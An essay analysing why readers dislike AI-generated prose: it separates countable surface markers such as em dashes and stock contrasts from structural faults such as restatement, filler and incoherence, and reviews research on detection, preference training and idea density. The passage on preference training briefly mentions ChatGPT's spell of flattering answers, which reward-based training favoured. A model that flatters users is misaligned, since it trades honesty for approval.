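# Surface Complaints and Deeper Failures in AI Writing, and Why Readers Struggle to Say What Is Wrong

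## Two kinds of complaint about machine prose

Machine prose is text written by a large language model, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that has learned to write from a vast amount of existing text. Many readers dislike it, and when asked why, they usually name a visible habit, such as the em dash (—), a stock word like "delve", or a sentence of the form "it's not X, it's Y". These habits are real, and some people find them grating in themselves. But much of what is wrong with bad machine prose lies in what it says and how its ideas connect, which readers often sense but can't describe.

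*Leave the em-dash alone*, an essay in the linguist Colin Gorrie's newsletter, The Dead Language Society, includes a paragraph about patience of the kind he expects from a chatbot. The paragraph opens with "Language learning isn't a sprint — it's a marathon", follows with three more contrasts with the same structure, and ends with "the kind of wisdom only bilinguals have".

Suppose a reader says this passage sounds like AI and points to the dash. The writer removes it: "Language learning isn't a sprint. It's a marathon." The reader still dislikes the paragraph, because it uses four rhetorical contrasts to say that learning a language takes a long time. The reader's reaction was sound, but the dash was a poor explanation for it. Gorrie makes the paragraph's point in one short, flat sentence and sees little reason to add to it, since everyone already knows it.

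In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would finally follow a standing instruction to leave out em dashes, Gizmodo reported. Two months later, users complained that the prose of GPT-5.2, a newer model, was "unwieldy" and "hard to read", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Altman agreed and blamed a decision to put coding and reasoning first. The two episodes have no known connection, and the complaints differ in kind, because a reader can search a text for em dashes but not for whatever makes it unwieldy.

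### From punctuation to plot

The em dash is a surface marker, a feature of wording, punctuation or sentence pattern that a person can count without understanding the text. The problem that remained in the paragraph about patience is a structural failure, meaning a fault in what a text says, how its parts connect or how it is built, which persists when the wording changes. A rough test for a structural failure is whether the complaint still applies after rewording every sentence.

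The editor Eve Fairbanks makes a complaint that easily passes this test, because changing the words wouldn't fix the problem. In a passage that appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The LLM Style* (2026), she objects that machine writing can't really be argued with, because there is "no train of thought" underneath it.

The two definitions mark the ends of a scale, because they turn on how much of a text someone has to understand in order to find the fault, and understanding comes in degrees. A dash requires none. "Delve" requires a list of suspect words. "It's not X, it's Y" is a little harder: a program can search for the "not", but the same device also works without one. Gorrie, in *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, gives Alexander Pope's line "To err is human; to forgive, divine" as a case. Only a reader who knows that human and divine are opposites will see a contrast there at all. (Language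 models favour the explicit kind, Gorrie observes, which makes theirs easier to catch.)

Lists of three fall somewhere between surface complaints and deeper failures. Gorrie asked Claude for a letter persuading a friend to move to another city, and the letter called a district of Portland "walkable, eclectic, and full of character". Anyone can count the three items, but a reader has to know what the words mean to notice that "full of character" adds next to nothing to "eclectic". A paragraph that says one thing four times, or an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, is a deeper failure, and the reader has to hold a whole passage in mind to notice it. Plot failures are furthest from the surface, because a reader has to read the story to know that its crisis resolves itself before anyone has lost anything.

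A single phrase can deserve both a surface complaint and a deeper one. Gorrie's example is the claim that learning a language takes "not just memorization, but transformation". The pattern is a surface marker and easy to count. The phrase also rebuts a claim that nobody had made, using a word, "transformation", that doesn't refer to anything in particular. Rewriting it as "memorization and also transformation" removes the marker but leaves the phrase just as empty. People who object to the pattern have often found a real problem and described it by its most visible feature.

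Gorrie himself blames a lack of proportion. The devices are old and respectable. Kennedy's speeches and the King James Bible use antithesis, and Churchill stacked parallel phrases inside parallel clauses in May 1940. In machine prose, he argues, every sentence gets the same effects however little it matters. Counting the devices would show the excess, but it wouldn't capture the difference in subject between Churchill's speech about a war and a chatbot's customer support email.

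### Authorship, quality and reasons

Readers who say "This sounds like AI" may mean that a machine wrote the text, that the text is bad, or that it is bad for a particular reason. These are separate judgments, but people who have made one tend to assume the other two.

Single markers are weak evidence of authorship. Brando Miranda is often told that his posts would look less generated with fewer em dashes, but he picked up the dash from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well* long before ChatGPT. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint* (2026), he argues that what matters is the writer's own baseline. This is right as a matter of probability, because a dash is evidence of a machine only to the extent that machines use dashes more than this particular writer does, and a lifelong dash user may use them about as often as a machine. Chatbots also differ in how often they use dashes. The University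 of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* describes an experiment in which one writer gave the same prompt to six chatbots. ChatGPT used eight em dashes in 573 words, while Gemini and Meta AI used none, so the absence of dashes doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The article concludes that clues become useful when they accumulate.

Detection software measures how predictable the wording is and how much the sentence structure varies, according to McGill University's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites two detectors that, by their makers' figures, can compare a machine text with a human one and correctly rate the machine text as more likely to be machine-written about 95 times in 100. So it is often possible to tell whether a machine wrote a text, but not from its punctuation.

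People are sometimes wrongly accused of being machines, and fear of the accusation can change how they write. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* opens with Jenny Campbell, who was answering a serious question about mental health on Reddit when another user accused her of being a chatbot. Gorrie deleted the dashes from a draft about Shakespeare for fear of the same accusation, then restored them all. He also quotes a professional writer in Archana Raghavan's eighteen-month ethnographic study who deliberately chose a clumsier sentence because the better one might arouse suspicion.

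Whether a text is bad is a different matter from who wrote it, since readers can find human writing bad and machine writing acceptable. Shaib and colleagues print a news article by a human journalist in which readers highlighted many passages as typical of slop. They also had professional copy editors judge a collection in which each human-written news article had at least one machine-written counterpart. On average, the editors labeled 36% of the articles "slop". Machines wrote at least half the collection, so the editors must have left a fair number of machine-written articles unlabeled.

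Even careful critics confuse whether a machine wrote a text with whether the text is good. Stabiner (2026), writing in the *Los Angeles Times*, rightly dismisses the em dash as proof of anything, but then claims that affectless language is the real giveaway and that writing as boring as your dullest relative probably came from a chatbot. This infers authorship from quality, although people can be boring too, as the comparison to a relative shows.

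One answer may reasonably bear on another. Fairbanks holds that writers who use AI to flesh out their ideas skip the thinking, which is the most important part of writing. If she is right, a reader who learns that a machine drafted an essay has some reason to expect, before reading it, that it lacks a train of thought. The essay may still prove the reader wrong. Knowing that a machine wrote a text may also explain how a fault got in, but it doesn't answer the third question, because a writer who wants to repair the text still has to find out what the fault is.

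### The word "slop"

The most popular word for bad machine output is "slop", once a farmyard word for wet pig feed. Its present sense began as slang on forums such as 4chan and Hacker News, where users applied it to the output of the AI image generators that appeared in 2022. The programmer Simon Willison championed the word on his blog in May 2024, and later that year Oxford shortlisted it for word of the year, based on a claimed 332% rise in use. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose it as their word of the year for 2025.

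The word "slop" caught on without an agreed definition. Shaib and colleagues start from Oxford's, which covers material from a large language model that people often view as "low-quality or inaccurate". This definition combines the material's source, a judgment of it and one possible reason for that judgment. Because the judgment rests on how people view the material, the definition leaves open whether they are right. When Shaib and colleagues asked 19 specialists, including linguists, journalists and philosophers, what makes a text slop, some named irrelevance, others repetition or false statements, and a few the tone. Eight of the 19 had never come across the word in connection with AI. A reader who calls a text slop is reporting a reaction, probably a sincere one, but an editor would need to ask what prompted it before acting on it.

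### How readers' choices shape the prose

This matters because people constantly ask machines to write. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), Rijo reported from OpenAI's data files that writing made up 21.4% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in September 2026. The files are based on a million messages a month, which a language model sorts by topic. The writing category includes editing a user's own text, personal messages, translation, summaries and fiction.

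The share has fallen a good deal from 34.1% in July 2024. The audience has meanwhile grown from about 700 million weekly users in 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion people by August 2026. The data omit organisations' accounts and so probably understate business use, as the company acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026). The proportion can be higher inside companies. Editing text alone accounts for almost a quarter of all use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). The category also leaves out other prose. Practical advice, now the largest category at 28.1%, mostly comes back as paragraphs of explanation, which can also ramble or contradict themselves.

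Readers' judgements help shape machine prose because developers train models on them. Training has two main stages. In the first, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. This stage doesn't train it to favour good writing over bad, so it matches the quality of the text it is given.

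The second stage uses human choices, usually collected through pairwise comparison, in which a reader sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. People are slow and expensive, and training needs far more verdicts than they can give. Developers therefore use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Its training pushes the scores of winning answers above those of losing ones. In the standard formula, the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a reader will pick one answer over the other. If the scores are equal, so are the odds, and if they differ by one point, the reader should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a person having to read them, and the software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

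A choice between two texts records only which one the reader preferred. The reader may have rejected a text because its argument went nowhere, but if that text also had more dashes, the reward model can learn which difference mattered only if other pairs in the data separate the two. Some projects also ask readers for a rationale, a written reason for their judgement. The basic method doesn't use rationales, and they are only as accurate as readers' accounts of their own reactions, so the reader of the paragraph about patience would have written "em dash".

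Choices of this kind may have helped to produce the em dash problem. Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, which features this exchange, also includes a rival explanation from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who says that AI companies scanned millions of older printed books for training and the models picked up their punctuation. If Altman's account is right, readers are complaining about something that readers chose. When users similarly objected to a spell of flattery from ChatGPT, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed, in remarks that Fortune quoted, that flattering answers probably win side by side but become unbearable when they are everywhere. A pairwise comparison covers only two answers, so it can't measure the irritation that builds up over many.

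Developers can also replace the human reader with an automated judge, a language model that rates or compares texts. Such a judge is cheap, can run without breaks, and produces a fluent rationale for every verdict, but finding the faults in a text is harder. Shaib and colleagues asked capable reasoning models to identify slop in a text and pick out the passages responsible, and the models could not do it reliably.

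## Surface markers: how they are counted and why they change

A few lines of code can count the dashes in a text, but finding what is wrong with the text is hard for a machine. Deciding how many dashes are too many is also harder than counting them, because people use dashes and stock phrases too. A count means little until someone compares it with how often people use the same feature in the same kind of writing.

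The usual method compares two collections of text on the same topics, one written by people and one by a model. The topics have to match because if the people wrote about football and the model about diets, "calories" would look like a sign of machine writing. A program counts how often a feature appears per thousand words in each collection, then divides the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model uses the feature twice as often as people do.

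*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counts the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The phrase appeared 0.134 times per thousand words in 4,744 papers from 2019, before chatbots were common, and 0.993 times per thousand in 1,821 papers from 2026. At those rates, a 7,000-word paper would have had about one "rather than" in 2019 and about seven in 2026. Nobody knows how much of any 2026 paper a machine wrote, and the two groups differ in topic, so the team also had GPT models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real ones. The phrase was even more common in the GPT-written papers.

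Raw word counts can mislead when one set of texts is longer than the other. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compares reports that Carnegie Mellon undergraduates wrote in 2021 and 2022 with reports from 2024 and 2025. "Enhance" appeared 14 times in the earlier reports and 122 times in the later ones, which is 8.7 times as many. But the later reports contain about 15% more text, so the word's rate was about 7.6 times as high. "Underscore" went from no occurrences to 35, so its increase can't be expressed as a ratio.

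### Which humans?

A ratio also depends on which people the models are compared with. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), one of the larger studies, by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics from nine models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of the nine, used em dashes about as often as the people did. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) gives Opus 5's rate as 2.92 per thousand words.

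The web pages sampled for Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* give a much lower baseline. Those from the first half of 2023 had about 0.58 em dashes per thousand words, and Claude Opus 5 uses them at five times that rate. Both baselines are valid, but they cover different kinds of text. Graphite chose articles, while Pew sampled web pages in general, and pages such as product listings presumably contain few dashes.

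Genre matters as much. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compared how often three Claude models and people used sentences of the "not X, but Y" family in different genres. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per ten thousand words and people 14.9 times, a ratio of 2.2. In informal answers to questions, the ratio was only about 0.2, because people correct themselves freely there and the models hardly do. A single average would have hidden both differences. The figures are uncertain, though, because the samples were small and the human speeches came from speakers such as Lincoln and Jefferson. Boggia also concedes that neither result would be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once.

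Simple programs also miscount. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the counter by hand, 82% of its matches in machine text were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human text, because people also use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Such errors inflate the human rate, which probably makes the machine's excess look smaller than it is.

### Grammatical habits

Lists of AI giveaways mostly stop at punctuation, words and short phrases, but researchers also count grammatical features, and some count features of plot. Software can count grammatical features after labelling each word's part of speech. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), by Alex Reinhart and colleagues, measured how often models use present participial clauses, the "-ing" phrases attached to a main clause. GPT-4o produced two in one sentence about a fight: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring,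 evading Show's heavy blows." Models trained to follow instructions used these clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" from "destroy") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate.

According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. Even when asked for only light edits, models raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas people revising an essay typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

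Readers rarely complain about these markers. A person who finds an edited essay stiff is unlikely to report that half its pronouns are gone. No single participle is a mistake, and an excess of them shows only over several pages.

The table puts these grammatical habits beside some of the phrases and punctuation that Druck counted.

| Feature | Model | Rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Em dash | GPT-6 Astra | 0.12 |
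| Corrective framing ("rather than", "not just") | GPT-6 Astra | 12 |
| Intensifiers ("absolutely", "highly") | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 |
| "less like a … and more like" | Claude Opus 5 | about 105 |
| Present participial clauses | Instruction-trained models of 2024 | 2 to 5 |
| Nominalizations | Instruction-trained models of 2024 | 1.5 to 2 |

The phrases have far higher ratios than the grammatical features, but a ratio doesn't show how common a feature was to begin with. People hardly ever write "less like a … and more like", so even if AI uses it at 105 times the human rate, a reader may get through several articles without seeing it. Nouns formed from verbs, like "destruction", are so common that nearly doubling their rate changes how every page reads.

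A program that combines many grammatical features can also pick out machine text. Colando and colleagues' program used the rates of 66 features to sort student reports, expert articles and machine texts with 99.5% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the program was partly distinguishing types of document. The machine texts were continuations of published research papers, while the students were analysing things like bike rentals and New York housing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) looked only at scientific text and found more negations and adverbial clauses in the machine versions, and fewer dates. Its statistical model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

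### Why famous markers disappear

By September 2026, the em dash, the most famous marker, had nearly disappeared from the writing of some leading models. Druck found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a set of other well-known markers 29% less often. But it used corrective framing, which defines a thing by what it isn't, 12 times as often as people did.

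Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went further, using about one em dash in every 67,000 words, Franzen reports, compared with one in every 340 for Claude Opus 5. But Graphite still counted 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that the new model used at least twice as often as people, slightly down from 2,666 for Claude Opus 5. Some habits also became more common. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as its predecessor.

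The figure of 2,548 sounds worse than it is, because twice the human rate is an arbitrary threshold and overlapping phrases can presumably count more than once. On Graphite's measure of overall word choice, the gap between the model and the human sample had shrunk by 19%. Still, most of the model's other habits did not change when the famous one was removed.

Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that he suspects developers run "targeted evals", or tests for particular habits they want to remove. OpenAI's 2025 announcement about em dashes is consistent with his suspicion. Em dashes are also easy to test for, because each is a single character that can be counted without error. Readers rarely complain about "can help you", so developers have little reason to test for it.

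Corrective framing is harder to explain this way, because plenty of people complain about it. It also isn't impossible to remove. In Boggia's Italian tests, one line of instruction cut the "not X, but Y" family of sentences by about 70% in speeches and argumentative essays. Further training of a small open model on 797 plain rewrites cut it by about 98%. But Boggia counted only that family, so the models may have switched to other corrective forms that the counting program didn't match.

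Zamaraeva and colleagues expect this. They found that the raters behind public training data, both people and language models, favour answers containing "rather than", as do publicly available reward models. They conjecture that penalising one phrase leaves this preference in place, so training pushes the model towards another phrase with the same effect. Graphite's figures for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this conjecture, but they can't show that the model replaced dashes with corrections.

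Writers also remove well-known markers. Colando and colleagues describe research on British psychology students' use of eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve" and "pivotal". Their use of these words rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and then fell in 2025, possibly because the students were hiding their use of AI. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, treats such avoidance as one way language models change the language.

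The Carnegie Mellon students' grammar, meanwhile, had become more like AI's. Their reports from 2024 and 2025 used present participles more often than the earlier ones by 0.93 of a standard deviation, which is nearly as much as reports typically vary between students. Students can easily search a draft for "delve", but they would have to know about the extra participles to look for them.

The human baseline also changes. "Delve" and "meticulous" became more common in conversational podcasts after ChatGPT's release, according to research by Hiromu Yakura cited in Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. On the web pages that Pew Research Center sampled, em dashes roughly doubled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, and "not X, but Y" sentences increased even more. Some of that is surely machine text, and some may be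 people picking up the style. A ratio comparing model output with today's web would therefore shrink even if the models never changed, so there is good reason to use human text from before ChatGPT as the baseline.

### Denying what nobody said

A high ratio doesn't make a feature a fault. "Not X, but Y", for example, is sometimes the right construction.

Boggia classifies the "not X but Y" pattern as epanorthosis, the classical term for going back to correct what one has just said. Cicero used it against the conspirator Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Cicero was correcting a weaker claim that his audience had just heard. One of Boggia's examples of machine style is "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change," but nobody has made a weaker claim for this to correct. It also denies something true, since Boggia's plain version begins "I work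 as a consultant."

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, turned this intuition into a test for the Mandarin version of the construction. They first looked for defects, such as denying a true statement or attributing a view to someone who doesn't hold it. If they found none, they asked whether the context had made X a real possibility, and then whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. Their example is "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". This is useful to someone who has just upgraded their processor and seen no improvement. It is unneeded if nobody had suspected the processor, and redundant if the answer has already ruled it out.

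Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Of 307 machine uses, only four were defective, but 52.8% were unneeded or redundant. In 24.1% of machine uses, the context gave no reason to mention the denied idea, compared with 12.1% of human uses. Multiplying the higher frequency by the higher share suggests that these models deny things nobody suggested 5 to 18 times as often as people do. This range is very rough because the human share comes from only 33 uses, and a language model applied the labels before the researchers audited them.

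Repetition makes the fault easier to notice. Two members of the Zamaraeva team labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. At that rate, a paper with seven uses has a roughly even chance of containing at least one annoying one (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). The annoying uses were also more often straw men, rejecting a position that no competent author would hold.

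A writer can repair a sentence that denies X in order to assert Y by asking who believes X. If nobody does, the writer can cut the denial, and Y has to stand on its own, which "I am an architect of change" does not. Automated judges don't seem to distinguish needed denials from unneeded ones. When Peng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 choose between answers with and without the denial, it tended to prefer those with it, just as strongly when the denial was unneeded.

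### How a style comes to sound like a machine

Readers learn what a chatbot sounds like from reading chatbots and from other people's complaints about them, not by calculating ratios. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) explains this with the linguist Asif Agha's term enregisterment, the process by which people come to recognise a set of language features as the way a certain type of person speaks or writes. Agha's example was Received Pronunciation, the "posh" British accent. It came to sound upper-class through boarding schools, novels, newspapers and a few centuries of people remarking on how others talked, not because of anything inherent in its vowels.

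The same thing is happening to machine prose. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro opened her University of Western Australia article with lines she had written to sound like a chatbot ("It's not a fad. It's an undeniable revolution."), then asked readers whether a machine had produced them. This works only if readers already know the style.

Once people associate em dashes with AI, the association no longer depends on how models actually write. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI because of an em dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The sentence was "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making", so users may have blamed the dash when the "isn't just X, it's Y" construction was what sounded like AI. By September 2026 an em dash was even weaker evidence of AI use. If it could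 only have come from GPT-6 Astra or the average writer in Graphite's human sample, it was about eight times as likely to have come from the human.

Mistakes of this kind most affect people whose schools taught the style. *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, by marcusolang, describes a proposal that took days to write. The recipient asked for "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. The writer admits the resemblance, including the balanced sentences, linking phrases and dashes, and traces it to the English composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Pupils had forty minutes to write an essay, and they learned to open with a proverb, choose "strode purposefully" over "walked", and return to the proverb at the end. Teachers read the best essays of past years aloud as models, and the English that pupils copied was that of colonial administrators and headmasters.

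The essay argues that language models sound like a Kenyan pupil with top marks because both learned from the same sort of formal, published English. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because *Do LLMs write like humans?* found that Llama 3's writing became less like human writing after instruction training, which comes after the model has learned from books.

The accusation is unfair whatever the explanation, because an accuser who treats balanced sentences as proof is comparing the writer with an imagined average instead of with people who had the same schooling. Software may not correct this error. The program that Colando and colleagues built classified none of 170 student reports from before ChatGPT as machine text, but all the students were taking the same course at the same American university. marcusolang argues that commercial detectors penalise predictable wording and sentences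 of similar length, both of which Kenyan schools reward.

Such a suspicion can now put a writer's career or a great deal of money at risk. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* describes a manuscript by the writer Falade that reportedly drew an offer of more than $2 million before his agents withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI to write the book and says racial bias shaped the response. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) covers a similar dispute over the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, whose story won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Both accusations remain in dispute, and a list of markers can't settle either. Some experienced readers judge authorship well, but they use much more than a list.

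Teachers face a milder form of the problem. In *Model Style Is So Cringe*, ruth describes warning students off phrases that chatbots overuse. Some of the international students replied that this was how they had learned to write academic English. After that, ruth became more careful, and now also worries about students who remove every dash and contrast to avoid suspicion, because chatbots' habits still determine how they write. The classes now practise asking whether a sentence needs the device, and students keep a contrast if it separates two things a reader might confuse.

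## Explanatory prose: sentences that connect without adding up

Asking whether a contrast is needed improves individual sentences, but explanatory prose often fails between sentences, when each leads smoothly to the next and the reader still learns very little. Linguists distinguish cohesion from coherence. Cohesion is the visible links in a text, such as repeated words, pronouns that refer back, and connectives like "however". Coherence is whether the ideas follow from one another in a way a reader can understand.

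Links between sentences and overall coherence can each exist without the other. "My brother keeps bees. Bees are insects. Insects, however, have six legs, and six is therefore an even number" has links throughout but makes no overall point. "The bridge closed at noon. Ana missed her exam" has no linking word, but most readers will supply the connection without noticing.

The standard way of counting links between sentences comes from *Cohesion in English* (1976), by the linguists M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan. It counts ties, which are pairs of items in different sentences where a reader needs one to interpret the other, as "she" might depend on "Ana" in the sentence before. The book sorts ties into five kinds: reference ("she"), substitution ("the red one"), ellipsis (words the writer omits and the reader fills in), conjunction ("therefore") and lexical ties (repeated or related words).

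*The Cohesion Concept's Relationship to the Coherence of Text* (Tierney and Mosenthal, 1981) tested whether counting ties is a way to measure coherence. Twelve school students wrote essays on Nathaniel Hawthorne from the same outlines, and three teachers of college writing ranked the essays for coherence. The rankings bore no relation to the ties. Twelve students is a tiny sample, but there is also a good reason to expect this result, which the paper takes from the linguists Morgan and Sellner. A coherent biography of Churchill repeats "Churchill" and "he" because it is about Churchill. The repetition is a consequence of the coherence, so adding more of it won't make a muddled biography coherent. *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* (Carrell, 1982) also criticised using one to measure the other.

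Crossley and McNamara (2010), in *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, had two experienced writing teachers score 184 undergraduate essays. Their coherence ratings correlated strongly with the overall grades (0.80, where 1 is perfect). Software then counted the links in the same essays, and essays with more links of most kinds tended to have slightly lower coherence ratings. The correlation was −0.35 for references back to an earlier sentence and −0.19 for repeated content words. Both correlations are weak, and the 0.80 is probably inflated because the same people gave both scores.

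Crossley and McNamara favour the explanation that expert readers already know enough to fill the gaps, so unnecessary links get in their way. The essays were about familiar subjects such as television and equality. Crossley and McNamara also review earlier research in which readers new to a subject did benefit from explicit links, so cutting every "therefore" would be a mistake.

Chatbots rarely leave out the links between sentences. The Algorithmic Bridge's *10 Signs of AI Writing That 99% of People Miss* complains that models spell out every logical step and leave the reader nothing to do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) found "despite these challenges", a phrase that can follow almost anything, sixteen times in a ChatGPT-generated memoir of about 31,000 words.

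### Testing a paragraph

Readers can test for the most common faults without knowing who wrote the text. (Experts have labels for many of them, but often disagree about which label fits.)

Filler is often true of nearly any subject. "Good project management requires clear communication and careful planning" is true, and it stays true if you replace "project management" with "wedding catering". If an unrelated subject fits a sentence just as well, the reader learns nothing about the original one.

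Whole outlines can fail this swap test too. In *QUDsim*, Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a linguistic theory that treats each passage as the answer to an unstated question, such as what someone achieved early in life. They had GPT-4o split each document into segments, remove names and other specifics, and write a question or two for each segment. GPT-4o then looked for sentences in a second document that answered the same questions. Two documents count as similar if each answers the other's questions, even when they share few words.

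On this measure, machine-written obituaries of different people resembled one another more than human-written ones did. Obituaries by different models also shared outlines. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.2 matching pairs of consecutive segments per pair of documents, against 0.4 for GPT-4o and human writers. But Claude's obituaries matched the human ones slightly more often than they matched Gemini's. Only ten of the hundred documents were by people, and the models date from 2024. Some of the sharing is harmless, because any obituary has to mention that its subject died.

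Restatement is harder to notice, because each sentence repeats the claim in new words. The Algorithmic Bridge calls such repetition the treadmill effect. One test is to write in the margin what each sentence adds to the ones before it. Gorrie's paragraph about patience would get the same note four times. Phrases such as "ultimately" and "this means that" help hide the repetition, since they normally introduce a conclusion.

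Some of this repetition can be measured with a compression program, which stores repeated strings only once and so shrinks repetitive text the most. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), which compared documents of similar length, reports that machine documents became more compressible as they got longer, while human documents did not.

 

Massaro counted four-word sequences instead. In the ChatGPT memoir, the number of distinct sequences was 76% of the total, compared with 99% in an equally long stretch of Henry Adams's autobiography. Adams is a demanding comparison, but the gap also appeared between two collections of 8 million words each, with 69% for the machine-written collection and 89% for the human one. Massaro infers that people express more ideas in the same space. This assumes that different wording makes a different claim, but a model that restated the same point in new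 words each time would also score as varied.

Connectives can signal a relation that the content lacks. In "Remote work offers flexibility. Therefore, communication is essential," the word "however" would read just as well as "therefore", because the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. People write this way too. *Clause relations and macro patterns* (Basturkmen, 2002) notes that advanced learners of English may misuse and overuse conjunctions, which teachers often focus on in writing lessons. A student who has learned that good essays contain "moreover" can add the word without having a second reason to give.

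Readers generally take the grammatical subject to be what a sentence is about, so the wrong subject puts the emphasis in the wrong place. "The importance of regular filter cleaning lies in its role in preventing boiler failure" has "importance" as its subject, when it should be about the filter, as in "A dirty filter can stop the boiler." Nominalizations, which models overuse, make this mistake easy. A writer can test a passage by listing the subject of each main clause. If the list for a passage about boilers is "importance", "approach" and "understanding", the sentences are no longer about the boiler. Witte's *Topical Structure and Writing Quality* compared essays by 48 first-year students and found that topical structure, roughly what the sentences are about and how that develops, helped explain the quality scores that experienced readers gave.

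A passage can also give every point the same weight. Asking the writer to pick the one point they would keep usually exposes this. *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (Mills, 2026) describes a related problem that the editor Justis Mills had with an academic paper's abstract. Claude wrote a new abstract to satisfy the paper's reviewers, and it looked good. Mills noticed only while rewriting it from scratch that it included unneeded material and stressed things that weren't very important.

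Finally, some prose contains no claim that could turn out to be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge describes a "seesaw" sentence in which something has many benefits but something else involves several challenges. Readers can test a sentence by asking what evidence would show that it is false. A balanced sentence can pass this test. For example, a trial could refute either half of "The drug helps most patients, but one in ten gets headaches."

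### Counting ideas

These tests depend on judgement. A possible numerical alternative is what psychologists call propositional idea density, the number of ideas in a text divided by the number of words. An idea, or proposition, is anything in a sentence that could be true or false separately from the rest.

*Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* (Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2008) gives the example "The old gray mare has a very large nose." It contains five propositions: the mare has a nose, the mare is old, the mare is gray, the nose is large, and the nose is very large. The sentence has nine words, so its density is 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56. Common nouns such as "mare" don't count as propositions, and neither does tense. Propositions correspond roughly to verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, so a program can estimate the count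 without understanding the sentence.

An empty sentence can have a higher density than the sentence about the mare. "A truly good leader is always very clear and deeply honest" would work just as well for a teacher or a dentist, but by the same rules it has eight propositions ("good", "truly", "always", "clear", "very", "and", "honest", "deeply") in eleven words, a density of 0.73.

A low score isn't a fault either, since a beginner may well need less dense text. Covington (2009), in *Idea Density*, measured fourteen documents about inflation and monetary policy. News reports and introductory articles all scored below 0.5, while texts for experienced economic decision makers scored above it. Alan Greenspan's speeches, notorious for being packed with information, came near the top. Harrag, Sabil and colleagues (2024), in *Propositional density*, review research which found that readers take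 longer over denser sentences and remember less of them.

Idea density also seems to miss emptiness in speech. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* compared it with a separate measure of how much meaning people's speech contained and found almost no correlation (0.05) across 30 speakers. The idea density formula counts a proposition every time it recurs, and it counts a truism the same as a discovery. A more useful measure would count only propositions that are new to the text and specific to its subject, but identifying those requires understanding the text.

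The padding may also slow readers down. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that words in machine text were easier to predict from the words before them, which should make reading faster. But the words were also longer and rarer, and the predicted reading time per word was higher overall. These times are predicted from the wording and don't include the time a reader spends looking for the point.

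### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge. Version A has both the familiar markers and the structural failures:

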